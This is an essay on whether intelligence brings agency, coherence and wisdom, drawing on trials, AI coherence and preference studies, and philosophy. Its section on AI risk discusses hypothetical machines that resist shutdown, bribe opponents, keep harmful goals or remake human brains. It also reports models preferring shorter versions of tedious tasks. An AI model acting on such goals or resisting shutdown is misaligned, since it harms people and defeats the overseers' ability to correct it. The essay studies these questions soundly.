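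None of this research can show by itself that more self-control would have changed these lives. To test that, researchers have to increase some part of agency in a randomly chosen group and measure the effect.

### Teaching initiative in Togo

In *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (2017), Campos, Frese and colleagues did this with 1,500 small businesses in Lomé, Togo. The owners had all applied to a World Bank-funded government project. They had been in business for at least a year and were 41 years old on average, with nine years of education. Just over half were women. The typical business earned about $84 a month in profit. Only 37% kept accounts, and fewer than 5% had a written budget.

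The researchers grouped the businesses in threes with similar profits, then randomly assigned one business in each group to standard business training, one to personal initiative training and one to no training. Standard training covered accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a business. Personal initiative training taught owners to start things without being told to, look for new opportunities, set goals, plan, learn from feedback and overcome obstacles. Campos and colleagues define personal initiative as a "self-starting, future-oriented, and persistent proactive mindset", which covers much of what people mean by agency.

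Both courses lasted 36 hours over four weeks in April 2014. A trainer then visited each owner for three hours a month for four months. About 84% of the owners invited to each course attended, and the researchers included the rest in their comparisons. They surveyed the businesses four times over the next two and a half years.

| Average result compared with no training | Standard training | Personal initiative training |
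|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | 11% higher (not statistically significant) | 30% higher |
| Approximate 95% range for profit | 3% lower to 25% higher | 15% to 44% higher |
| Monthly sales | 6% higher (not statistically significant) | 17% higher |
| Innovation, in standard deviations | 0.12 higher | 0.31 higher |

The initiative course raised profits more than the other course did, and the difference was statistically significant. This direct comparison is needed because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be almost the same size. The difference in sales could be due to chance. Neither course affected whether businesses survived. The initiative course cost $756 per owner and raised profits by about $60 a month, so it paid for itself in about a year.

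Owners on the standard course used more good business practices afterwards. Those on the initiative course improved by almost as much, although their course didn't focus on these practices. They also introduced more new products, and these were more often their own ideas than copies of what other businesses sold. They invested and borrowed more. Profits rose among both the least and the most profitable businesses, so a few large successes don't account for the average increase.

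The trial is strong evidence that agency can be what people lack. The owners earned more after 36 hours of classes, which are unlikely to have made them much more intelligent. But the course taught people how to plan and spot opportunities as well as encouraging them to act, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of willingness. The course also overlaps with those in the Italian trials, where training founders to test their ideas raised revenue. The Togolese owners had already started a business and applied for help, so the results may not apply to people who never start. The researchers also didn't report whether the more intelligent owners gained more, which would have shown whether initiative and ability strengthen each other.

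### Overthinking

Intelligence may sometimes reduce agency. Hamlet complains that resolution is "sicklied o'er with the pale cast of thought", and people often say someone is too clever to make up their mind. A quick thinker sees more options and more ways each could go wrong, and has to spend time comparing them.

If this were common, people with greater ability should worry more, be more cautious and procrastinate more. Stanek and Ones found that ability correlated at 0.28 with enjoying mental effort and at 0.19 with introspection, so able people do seem to think more, including about themselves. But ability correlated at −0.07 with anxiety, −0.08 with cautiousness and 0.23 with being active and energetic. Only the result for procrastination was in the expected direction, and it was too weak to distinguish from zero. Ability correlated at −0.05 with avoiding procrastination, which means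 the more able of two people would be better at avoiding it 48% of the time.

These figures are evidence against overthinking as a typical drawback of intelligence, but they don't test it directly. To do that, researchers would need to record how long people spend on real decisions and what they lose by waiting. Overthinking could badly affect a few very able people even if its average effect is near zero. But Brown and colleagues found no level of ability above which people began to do worse in life.

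Some overthinking is bad judgement about when to stop. Someone who spends ten hours choosing between two laptops that differ in value by $50 has spent more time than the choice is worth, and a better reasoner ought to notice this. The stereotype that intelligent people overthink may survive partly because articulate people give more memorable reasons for doing nothing than people who just never got round to acting.

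### Intelligence without goals

In people, ability and agency are only loosely related. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah considers whether a mind could have great ability but no agency. Shah imagines a system with a part that predicts the future very accurately and knows how to bring about different outcomes, but this knowledge doesn't affect what the system does. The system might only twitch, or always choose the action whose name begins with the letter A.

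Shah was answering an argument that any highly intelligent agent must pursue goals because it will maximise expected utility. But one can describe any behaviour at all as maximising something. Let *h* be everything that has happened to the agent so far and *a* the action it could take next. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

By this measure, the twitching system gets the highest possible score just by twitching. So an agent that maximises some utility function may not be pursuing anything in the ordinary sense.

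The system would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but it could be very intelligent if we define intelligence as a capacity for prediction and planning.

One reply is that a system can't reason very well without pursuing some goals, at least within its own thinking. To prove a theorem, a mathematician chooses a smaller result that might help, works on it, and drops it if it leads nowhere. Someone forecasting an election has to decide which polls to trust and what to check next. A reader commenting on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) made the related point that a system designed to do anything must at least care about doing that thing.

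Shah's example holds if the predictions come from a fixed procedure, as a calculator's answers do. We don't know how well a system can predict without any search for useful questions. But even a system that did search would need goals only about its own reasoning, much as a mathematician can work on a proof for years without dealing with the outside world.

Katja Grace distinguishes between weakly having goals, or being drawn towards some outcomes at least some of the time, and strongly having them, or pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace argues that an agent with weak goals has a reason to become more consistent. Shah thinks this makes sense, but that the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals is poorly supported. Shah also agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching system, so the example shows only that intelligence doesn't logically imply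 having goals.

Hunger, boredom and rent give nearly everyone some goals, so people don't closely resemble Shah's system. But the data on people fit the idea that pursuing goals in thought is different from pursuing them in life. People with higher ability enjoy thinking more than others do but are hardly any more persistent.

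## Whether more intelligent agents are more consistent

People can work hard towards their goals and still make no progress if their efforts cancel out, like someone who saves all week and gambles the money away on Saturday. Grace argued that an agent with even weak goals has a reason to become more consistent, and intelligent agents might be the best at noticing when their efforts conflict. But the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are.

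Sohl-Dickstein questions the fear that a very intelligent machine would relentlessly pursue one badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would have to be far more single-minded than any person. But people, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, often sabotage themselves and change their goals. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that acting only for one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder for a more complex system to meet.

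### A survey of 60 agents

Coherence has no accepted measure, so Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 acquaintances for their judgement, without telling them the hypothesis. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein asked the coherence group how well they could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself.

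Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The volunteers also judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another explanation for the result, which is that people may find it harder to work out what a clever creature is doing. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. The choice of organisations may also have affected the result. If organisations can become famous by being either clever or single-minded, the two qualities can look opposed in a list of famous ones, just as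 ability and diligence can among students at a selective school.

Even if the volunteers were right, more intelligent agents might still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has 100 units of capability and applies 80% of them coherently, while another has 300 units and applies 50%. Their effective capabilities are 80 and 150, so the second agent is nearly twice as effective despite being less coherent. The first agent would be more effective only if the second applied less than about 27% of its capability coherently. Similarly, people may be less single-minded than amoebas, but they can kill huge numbers of them with bleach.

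### Measuring inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein later worked with other researchers to replace these opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 for a clock that is always ten minutes fast, because all of its error is bias, and 1 for a clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half, because all of its error is variance.

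The measure describes what kind of errors an agent makes, not how large they are, as two invented agents show:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Agent B's error is ten times smaller, but its error-incoherence is nine times higher.

The main experiments used models that can reason at length before answering: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions on topics such as being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each task. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two opposite answers about being disconnected.

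In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions the model took. Model size had a less uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors overall, and their error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

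Averaging several attempts reduces this kind of error. If Agent B averages nine independent answers, its variance falls from 0.009 to 0.001 and its total error from 0.01 to 0.002. But many actions, such as a job interview, can't be repeated and averaged.

### Criticisms of the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong user RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by "incoherent". By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, as is a broken program that gives the same answer to every question, while an excellent agent whose rare mistakes vary is very incoherent.

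The formula for the software tasks illustrates the problem, because it makes a model's error-incoherence on a single test equal to its pass rate. If the model's code passes the test in a share *p* of its attempts, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time is therefore scored as more incoherent (0.9) than one that passes 10% of the time (0.1). Better models don't automatically score higher over a whole set of tests, because the overall score also depends on how their failures are spread across the tests.

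Variation can also be part of a good strategy. A commenter on RobertM's critique points out that in some games the best players choose at random so that opponents can't predict them. Someone who always played rock in rock-paper-scissors would be consistent, but opponents would soon predict the move and win every round.

One of the researchers replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The group had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across repeated attempts, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for AI safety. The revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract used "incoherence".

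RobertM also thinks the original presentation overstated the results on model size. In another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. In a third family, Llama 3, it didn't rise even on the hardest group. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. So the experiments give little support to the theory that intelligence itself makes agents less coherent, but they also don't show that greater intelligence removes inconsistency.

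Models reason for longer on harder questions, which could confound the finding about long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but others remain. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of who answered them.

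Another commenter defended the measure as a clue to why an agent fails. A very capable agent with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it is consistently pursuing that goal, while a confused agent should fail in many different ways. Similarly, a guest who breaks something different at each visit is probably clumsy, but if silver is missing after every visit, the guest is probably a thief.

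### Whether preferences become more consistent

Other researchers have tested whether AI models' choices are consistent, and some of their results suggest the opposite. An agent's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers, three swaps will cost it $3 and leave it with what it started with.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 AI models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, became rarer as the models became more capable. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The larger a model was, the better a single ranking of the outcomes predicted its choices.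 When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67). Some of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to choose an option by its position. Without the six most affected models, it was −0.60. When the choices were between professional tasks, excluding models in a similar way left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choosing by position is itself inconsistent.

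More consistent preferences don't necessarily make a model better at achieving the goals people give it. In the same study, more capable models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious job, such as putting words in alphabetical order. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a single ranking predicted about 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes. But according to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to get better work out of models.

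Models were much less consistent on a stricter test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best. In an invented example, an endangered species might die out in the worst version and recover fully in the best. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The average pass rate was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could usually tell which version was better, since they chose it about 97% of the time when they saw two versions side by side.

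The test is hard to pass because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model that gets each of the six steps right 92% of the time will pass only 61% of the comparisons, if the steps are independent. The test can also be too easy, because a model that ignores the differences between versions will pass, since its choices never dip. The average results for Opus 4.6 were notably flat.

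Size made no steady difference to the pass rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, but reasoning helped all three:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. It lowered the pass rate of one version of GLM-4.5, an open model, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models were much more consistent on outcomes about life and species than on those about religion or personal freedom, where the text they learned from contains more disagreement.

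Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger budget for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases. Their finding that errors were more inconsistent after longer reasoning came from cases where a model reasoned for longer than it usually did on a question. More time to think can make an agent more consistent, but an agent that needs unusually long may be struggling.

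Developers also train models to be consistent, so some of a more capable model's consistency may come from that training. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several projects that train models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. It adds that models' personalities still drift over long sessions.

### Two senses of coherence

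Some of this disagreement comes from using "coherence" to mean two things, which a commenter on RobertM's critique suggests naming separately. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, and absolute coherence is how much the agent can coordinate in total. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can coordinate far more today. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, relative coherence roughly corresponds to the fraction of its capability that an agent applies coherently, and absolute coherence to that fraction multiplied by the agent's capability.

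Learning can make people more capable while leaving their knowledge less well integrated than before. For example, someone who hurries through a mathematics textbook may become able to solve its exercises without seeing how the new theorems connect with anything else they know.

Success depends mainly on absolute coherence. An agent can't finish a long project unless it directs many steps towards the same result, however inconsistent the rest of its behaviour is. Another commenter notes that AI companies are deliberately trying to build models to do this over increasingly long tasks. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks, so AI models' absolute coherence has grown even if their remaining errors are still erratic.

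The survey question also grouped having many goals together with undermining oneself. Someone who takes up acrobatics as well as mathematics is harder to describe as pursuing a single goal, but the two interests needn't interfere with each other. By contrast, someone who keeps making and breaking the same resolution without changing their approach is working against themselves. Intelligent people may seem less coherent partly because they can manage more interests at once.

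None of these studies measured how consistently people of different ability behave. In the closest human evidence, measured intelligence barely correlates with persistence or self-control and correlates only modestly with patience. This fits the idea that more intelligent people have more capability but don't use a much larger share of it.

Becoming more coherent can make an agent less effective, because organising itself uses some of its capability. The agent with 300 units of capability and a coherent fraction of 50% has an effective capability of 150. If it uses 60 units to organise itself, it has 240 left for everything else. Its effective capability would then fall to 144 if the coherent fraction rose to 60%, but increase to 168 if the fraction rose to 70%.

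## Practical wisdom and the choice of ends

Consistent effort doesn't help someone who is pursuing the wrong goal. A person can plan well and work hard for thirty years to build a fortune, then realise that they would rather have spent the time with their children. The argument that intelligence helps people live better therefore needs a fourth premise, that the goals people choose are worth achieving. Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom gives a reason to doubt this premise.

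### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to find and take the steps toward whatever target a person has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is good, but is only villainy if the target is bad. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) requires both this ability and good ends, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) explains that some modern philosophers reject this conclusion.

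Practical wisdom also requires people to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle says that someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. He also says that young people can become excellent mathematicians but don't seem to become practically wise, because it takes experience to know particular cases. He calls the knowledge of the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless", because they didn't seek what is good for human beings.

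Aristotle writes that good character gives a person the right goal, while practical wisdom finds the way to it. But the goal of living well is too vague to act on until someone decides what it involves. For example, someone offered a job abroad while a parent is ill has to judge how much the job and being near the parent matter, and skill at finding means won't settle that.

### Four accounts of wisdom

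Modern philosophers disagree about what makes a person wise. One proposal, drawn from Plato's *Apology*, is that wisdom is a kind of humility. The oracle at Delphi declares that no one is wiser than Socrates, who is puzzled because he doesn't think he is wise. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all claim to know more than they do. On one reading, Socrates is wise because he believes he isn't. But this belief can't be enough to make someone wise, since many people hold it correctly. Admitting that one can't answer the great questions of philosophy isn't enough either, since a first-year student can do that.

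Others treat wisdom as knowledge of how to live. Stephen Grimm argues that a wise person knows what is important for wellbeing, where they stand in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. A lonely widower might know that friendship matters, that he has let his own friendships lapse, and that joining a choir would help. The hardest case for this account is someone who has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Dennis Whitcomb imagines a man who knows how to live well but is so depressed that his only ambition is to stay in his room. Whitcomb would call the man wise and take his advice. Critics reply that a wise person would at least try to get help.

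Sharon Ryan objects that if wisdom required knowledge, almost nobody from the distant past would count as wise, because so many of their beliefs have turned out to be false. She suggests that wisdom requires rational beliefs instead, both about living well and about academic subjects. Socrates can count as wise on this view, but rational beliefs can still lead to terrible advice. A doctor in 1700 may have had good reason, given the evidence available, to recommend bleeding a feverish patient.

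Jason Swartwood compares wisdom to the skill of an expert firefighter, who combines quick intuition with deliberation. The comparison explains how someone can judge well without a theory. Its main difficulty is that most skills have a fixed end. A firefighter can take for granted that fires are worth putting out, but a wise person has to decide what is worth doing. Cheng-hung Tsai, who defends a skill account, accepts that people can have a practical skill without being able to deliberate about its end. People also need feedback to develop a skill, as Matt Stichter notes, and it is much harder to find out whether one made the right moral choice than whether a fire is out.

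Two invented people show how these accounts differ. A brilliant swindler sells shares in a fund that doesn't exist. He understands what frightened savers want to hear, plans years ahead and never gets caught. A woman who left school at ten has a contented family and many friends. Her neighbours ask for her advice, which usually turns out well, though she can't always explain it.

| Account of wisdom | The swindler | The woman who left school |
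|---|---|---|
| Humility | Wise if he believes he isn't | Wise only if she doubts her own wisdom |
| Knowledge of how to live | Wise if knowing is enough, but not if he must also live that way | Wise, unless she needs to have a theory |
| Rational belief | Wise if his beliefs are rational, unless he must also be committed to living well | Doubtful, if she needs rational beliefs about academic subjects |
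| Skill | Skilled at fraud, but not wise if living well includes treating people decently | Wise, though she may not be able to teach others |

The skill account handles the woman best, but none of the four accounts can exclude the swindler just by describing how well he thinks. To exclude him, philosophers have to add a requirement about his ends, such as a commitment to living well or a conception of living well that rules out fraud. Whitcomb is willing to leave this requirement out and accept that a deeply evil person could be wise. Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "wise", and part is about whether the swindler would see what was wrong with his goal if he reasoned well enough.

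### Whether reason can correct ends

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that reason alone could not determine people's ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that people use reason to discover facts, including what causes what, but that only desires and feelings move them to act. A swindler can use reason to work out how to avoid arrest, but reason alone can't make him care about his victims. Hume even says it is not contrary to reason for a person to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his own finger.

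On this view, reasoning can still change what people want. Someone who wants to move to a town because it is quiet may stop wanting to after learning that it has an airport. Someone who wants both a promotion and free evenings may realize they can't have both and work out which they want more. In each case, reason supplies the information, but the change also depends on another desire.

Hume's opponents think that reflection can correct the ends themselves. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is moral and have a stronger motive to do it. Suppose the swindler thinks about a family he has ruined, decides that their suffering matters as much as his own, and gives up fraud. A follower of Kant can say that he recognised a reason that had always applied to him, while a follower of Hume can say that thinking about the family stirred a sympathy he already had. This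 disagreement is hard to settle by observing people, because a follower of Hume can always suggest a hidden desire to explain why someone changed.

Both sides can agree that people sometimes revise their ends after thinking about them. But intelligence would improve people's ends only if more intelligent people revised theirs more often or more successfully, and neither view of reason shows that they do.

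### Two meanings of intelligence in the case for AI risk

The same question arises in a well-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity, because the argument assumes that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people in almost every kind of thinking, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
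2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is human intelligence or more of the same kind. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the meaning changes, so they ask whether the argument would work with a single meaning.

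Müller and Cannon find the second premise implausible if both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A machine much better than people at every kind of thinking should be able to do so too. Defenders of the argument would need to explain why such a machine would stick to a goal like counting grains of sand.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. Programs already play the board game Go far better than people do, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this wider thinking to an army general's. A general has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a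 battle to win the war, while a foot soldier only has to find a good way to carry out an order. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so widely about winning would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn of extinction would then have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards. The other assumption is that the machine might see that its goal was wrong but have no motive to change it. They say the argument would then no longer need the second premise. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since even a purely instrumental system could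 do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but doubts it would often change it. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would have to compare the two goals by the standard it already has, which is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal.

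Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the more powerful machine will create and look after 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker accepts only because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, but it need not conclude that it is, any more than it need conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means winning more games of Go, then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, all else being equal. The machine can agree that keeping it is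 better in the sense of breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments without caring about that.

This answers the charge well. A Go program that realises it can't win while switched off has learned something about how to win. Realising that killing people is wrong would teach it nothing about that, so it would need a reason other than winning to change what it does.

Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that all intelligence is instrumental. He finds it hard to think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. But an ability can serve a person's goals and also change them, as when a student learns to analyse arguments to win debates and is then persuaded by an argument to change her goals. The paperclip example also assumes that the machine has a stable final goal and judges everything by it. Müller and Cannon doubt that this holds for general intelligence, and Häggström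 admits that his reasoning here is a little circular.

For intelligence to lead a machine to good goals, Häggström argues, objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it holds, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, for example, a machine might replace human brains with something that could feel more pleasure.

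The conclusion that there is a risk holds even if Müller and Cannon are right about general intelligence. They give reasons to think that a very intelligent machine could revise its goals, but people would be safe only if it did so reliably, in time, and in a good direction. The second premise is also stronger than the argument needs, because there is a risk as long as high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. An online reader of their paper imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each may give up some false beliefs about the other country, but it isn't obvious that either would stop putting their own country first.

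### How psychologists score wise reasoning

Psychologists who study wisdom mostly measure how people think about difficult situations, not which ends they choose. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studies how people reason about social conflicts. In research in Michigan, interviewers gave people three invented newspaper stories about conflicts in countries they didn't know well and, in a later session, three real letters to an advice column. One story was about immigrants to Tajikistan who wanted to keep their customs, while many Tajiks wanted them to assimilate. The interviewer asked what would happen next and why.

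Raters who didn't know the participants' ages then scored the answers from 1 to 3 on each of six features:

- **Limits of knowledge:** the person admits to not knowing, say, how strongly the Tajiks feel.
- **Other perspectives:** the person considers how the dispute looks to both the immigrants and the Tajiks.
- **Change:** the person recognises that customs and attitudes may be different in a generation.
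- **Flexibility:** the person describes several ways in which the dispute could develop.
- **Compromise:** the person looks for an arrangement that gives each side part of what it wants.
- **Resolution:** the person considers how the conflict could end.

To check the scoring, Grossmann asked 141 wisdom researchers and professionals to rank some of the answers by wisdom. They ranked the high-scoring answers above the low-scoring ones for five of the six stories.

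On average, more intelligent people score only slightly higher on measures of wisdom. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined results from eight measures and found a correlation of about 0.12 with intelligence. With that correlation, the more intelligent of two people would also be the wiser about 54% of the time.

The evidence that experience brings wisdom is mixed. In Michigan, older people scored considerably higher on wisdom than younger ones, even when Grossmann compared people with similar IQs and education. But among 186 people in Tokyo, age made no difference, and young Japanese adults scored higher than young Americans. Dong and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.05 between wisdom and age in published studies. So experience may be necessary for practical wisdom, as Aristotle thought, but growing older doesn't reliably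 produce it.

Schooling doesn't seem essential to wisdom. When Grossmann took IQ into account, more educated people in Michigan reasoned no more wisely than less educated people. *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* reports that, in an online survey of 2,145 Americans, people in states with a higher average social class reasoned less wisely about their own conflicts. A difference between states doesn't show that richer individuals reason less wisely. But neither study gives a reason to doubt that the woman who left school at ten could be wise.

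### Wise reasoning and wellbeing

*A route to well-being* (2013) compared wise reasoning with intelligence as a predictor of wellbeing in a random sample of Americans. The participants were 247 adults from the Michigan research, in which 57% of those invited agreed to take part. The analysis covered between 144 and 222 of them, depending on the question. The table gives standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, from an earlier analysis of the research. Positive ones mean that wiser reasoning went with greater wellbeing.

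| Aspect of wellbeing | Link with wise reasoning | After controlling for education, occupation, income and health |
|---|---|---|
| Less brooding | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Fewer negative feelings | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Better relationships | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| More positive words about conflicts | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| More positive feelings | −0.08 (not statistically significant) | −0.06 (not statistically significant) |

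On average, scores on the intelligence tests had almost no correlation with wellbeing. The only clear link was that people with more verbal knowledge reported fewer positive feelings. Wise reasoning was more strongly linked to wellbeing, but only modestly. If two people differ in wise reasoning, there is about a 61% chance that the wiser one broods less and about a 55% chance that the wiser one is more satisfied with life. Wiser people were less troubled but no more cheerful. The link between wise reasoning and the use of positive words may partly reflect how the reasoning was scored, since someone who expects a compromise will probably describe a conflict in more hopeful terms.

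The study can't show that wise reasoning made people's lives better. It may be easier to see the other side of a quarrel when one is calm and has supportive friends. The participants rated their life satisfaction a year after the interviews, but they may have been just as satisfied beforehand. Santos and Grossmann later used three rounds of a national American survey, covering 20 years, and found that wise reasoning predicts later wellbeing, according to a later paper by Grossmann's group. This makes it less likely that the link runs only from wellbeing to wise reasoning, though some other trait could still produce both.

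### Training by diary

Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021), in *Training for Wisdom*, tested whether people can learn to reason more wisely. They asked participants to keep a diary about their social lives and randomly assigned some to write about themselves in the third person. Someone called Chris would write "Chris feels" instead of "I feel". The aim was for these participants to see their own quarrels more as an outsider would.

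The first study lasted four weeks and had 149 participants, whose average age was 22. They skipped the exercise on days without a suitable social event, so they did it about nine times on average. The second study lasted a week, had 406 participants whose average age was 35, and added a group with no instructions about pronouns. Before and after the training, participants wrote about a recent conflict or annoying encounter. Raters who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning on five features similar to those in the Michigan research. The table shows the average change on a scale from 1 to 5.

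| Study | Third person | First person | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.13 | 0.02 (not statistically significant) | No such group |
| One week | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In both studies, the third-person group improved more than the others by a statistically significant margin, but the effects were small. At the end of the four-week study, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. At the end of the one-week study, the third-person group scored higher than each of the others, but the differences were equivalent to correlations of 0.08. All three groups improved in that study, so part of the gain may have come from keeping any diary, or from having done the writing task before.

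The participants reasoned more wisely about new conflicts without being prompted to write in the third person, which is better evidence than an improvement on the exercise itself. But raters judged what people wrote, not how they treated the other person. A month after the four-week study, participants did report more positive feelings towards people close to them with whom they had been in conflict. To learn whether those conflicts ended better, researchers would also need to ask the other people involved.

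### Doubts about the measures

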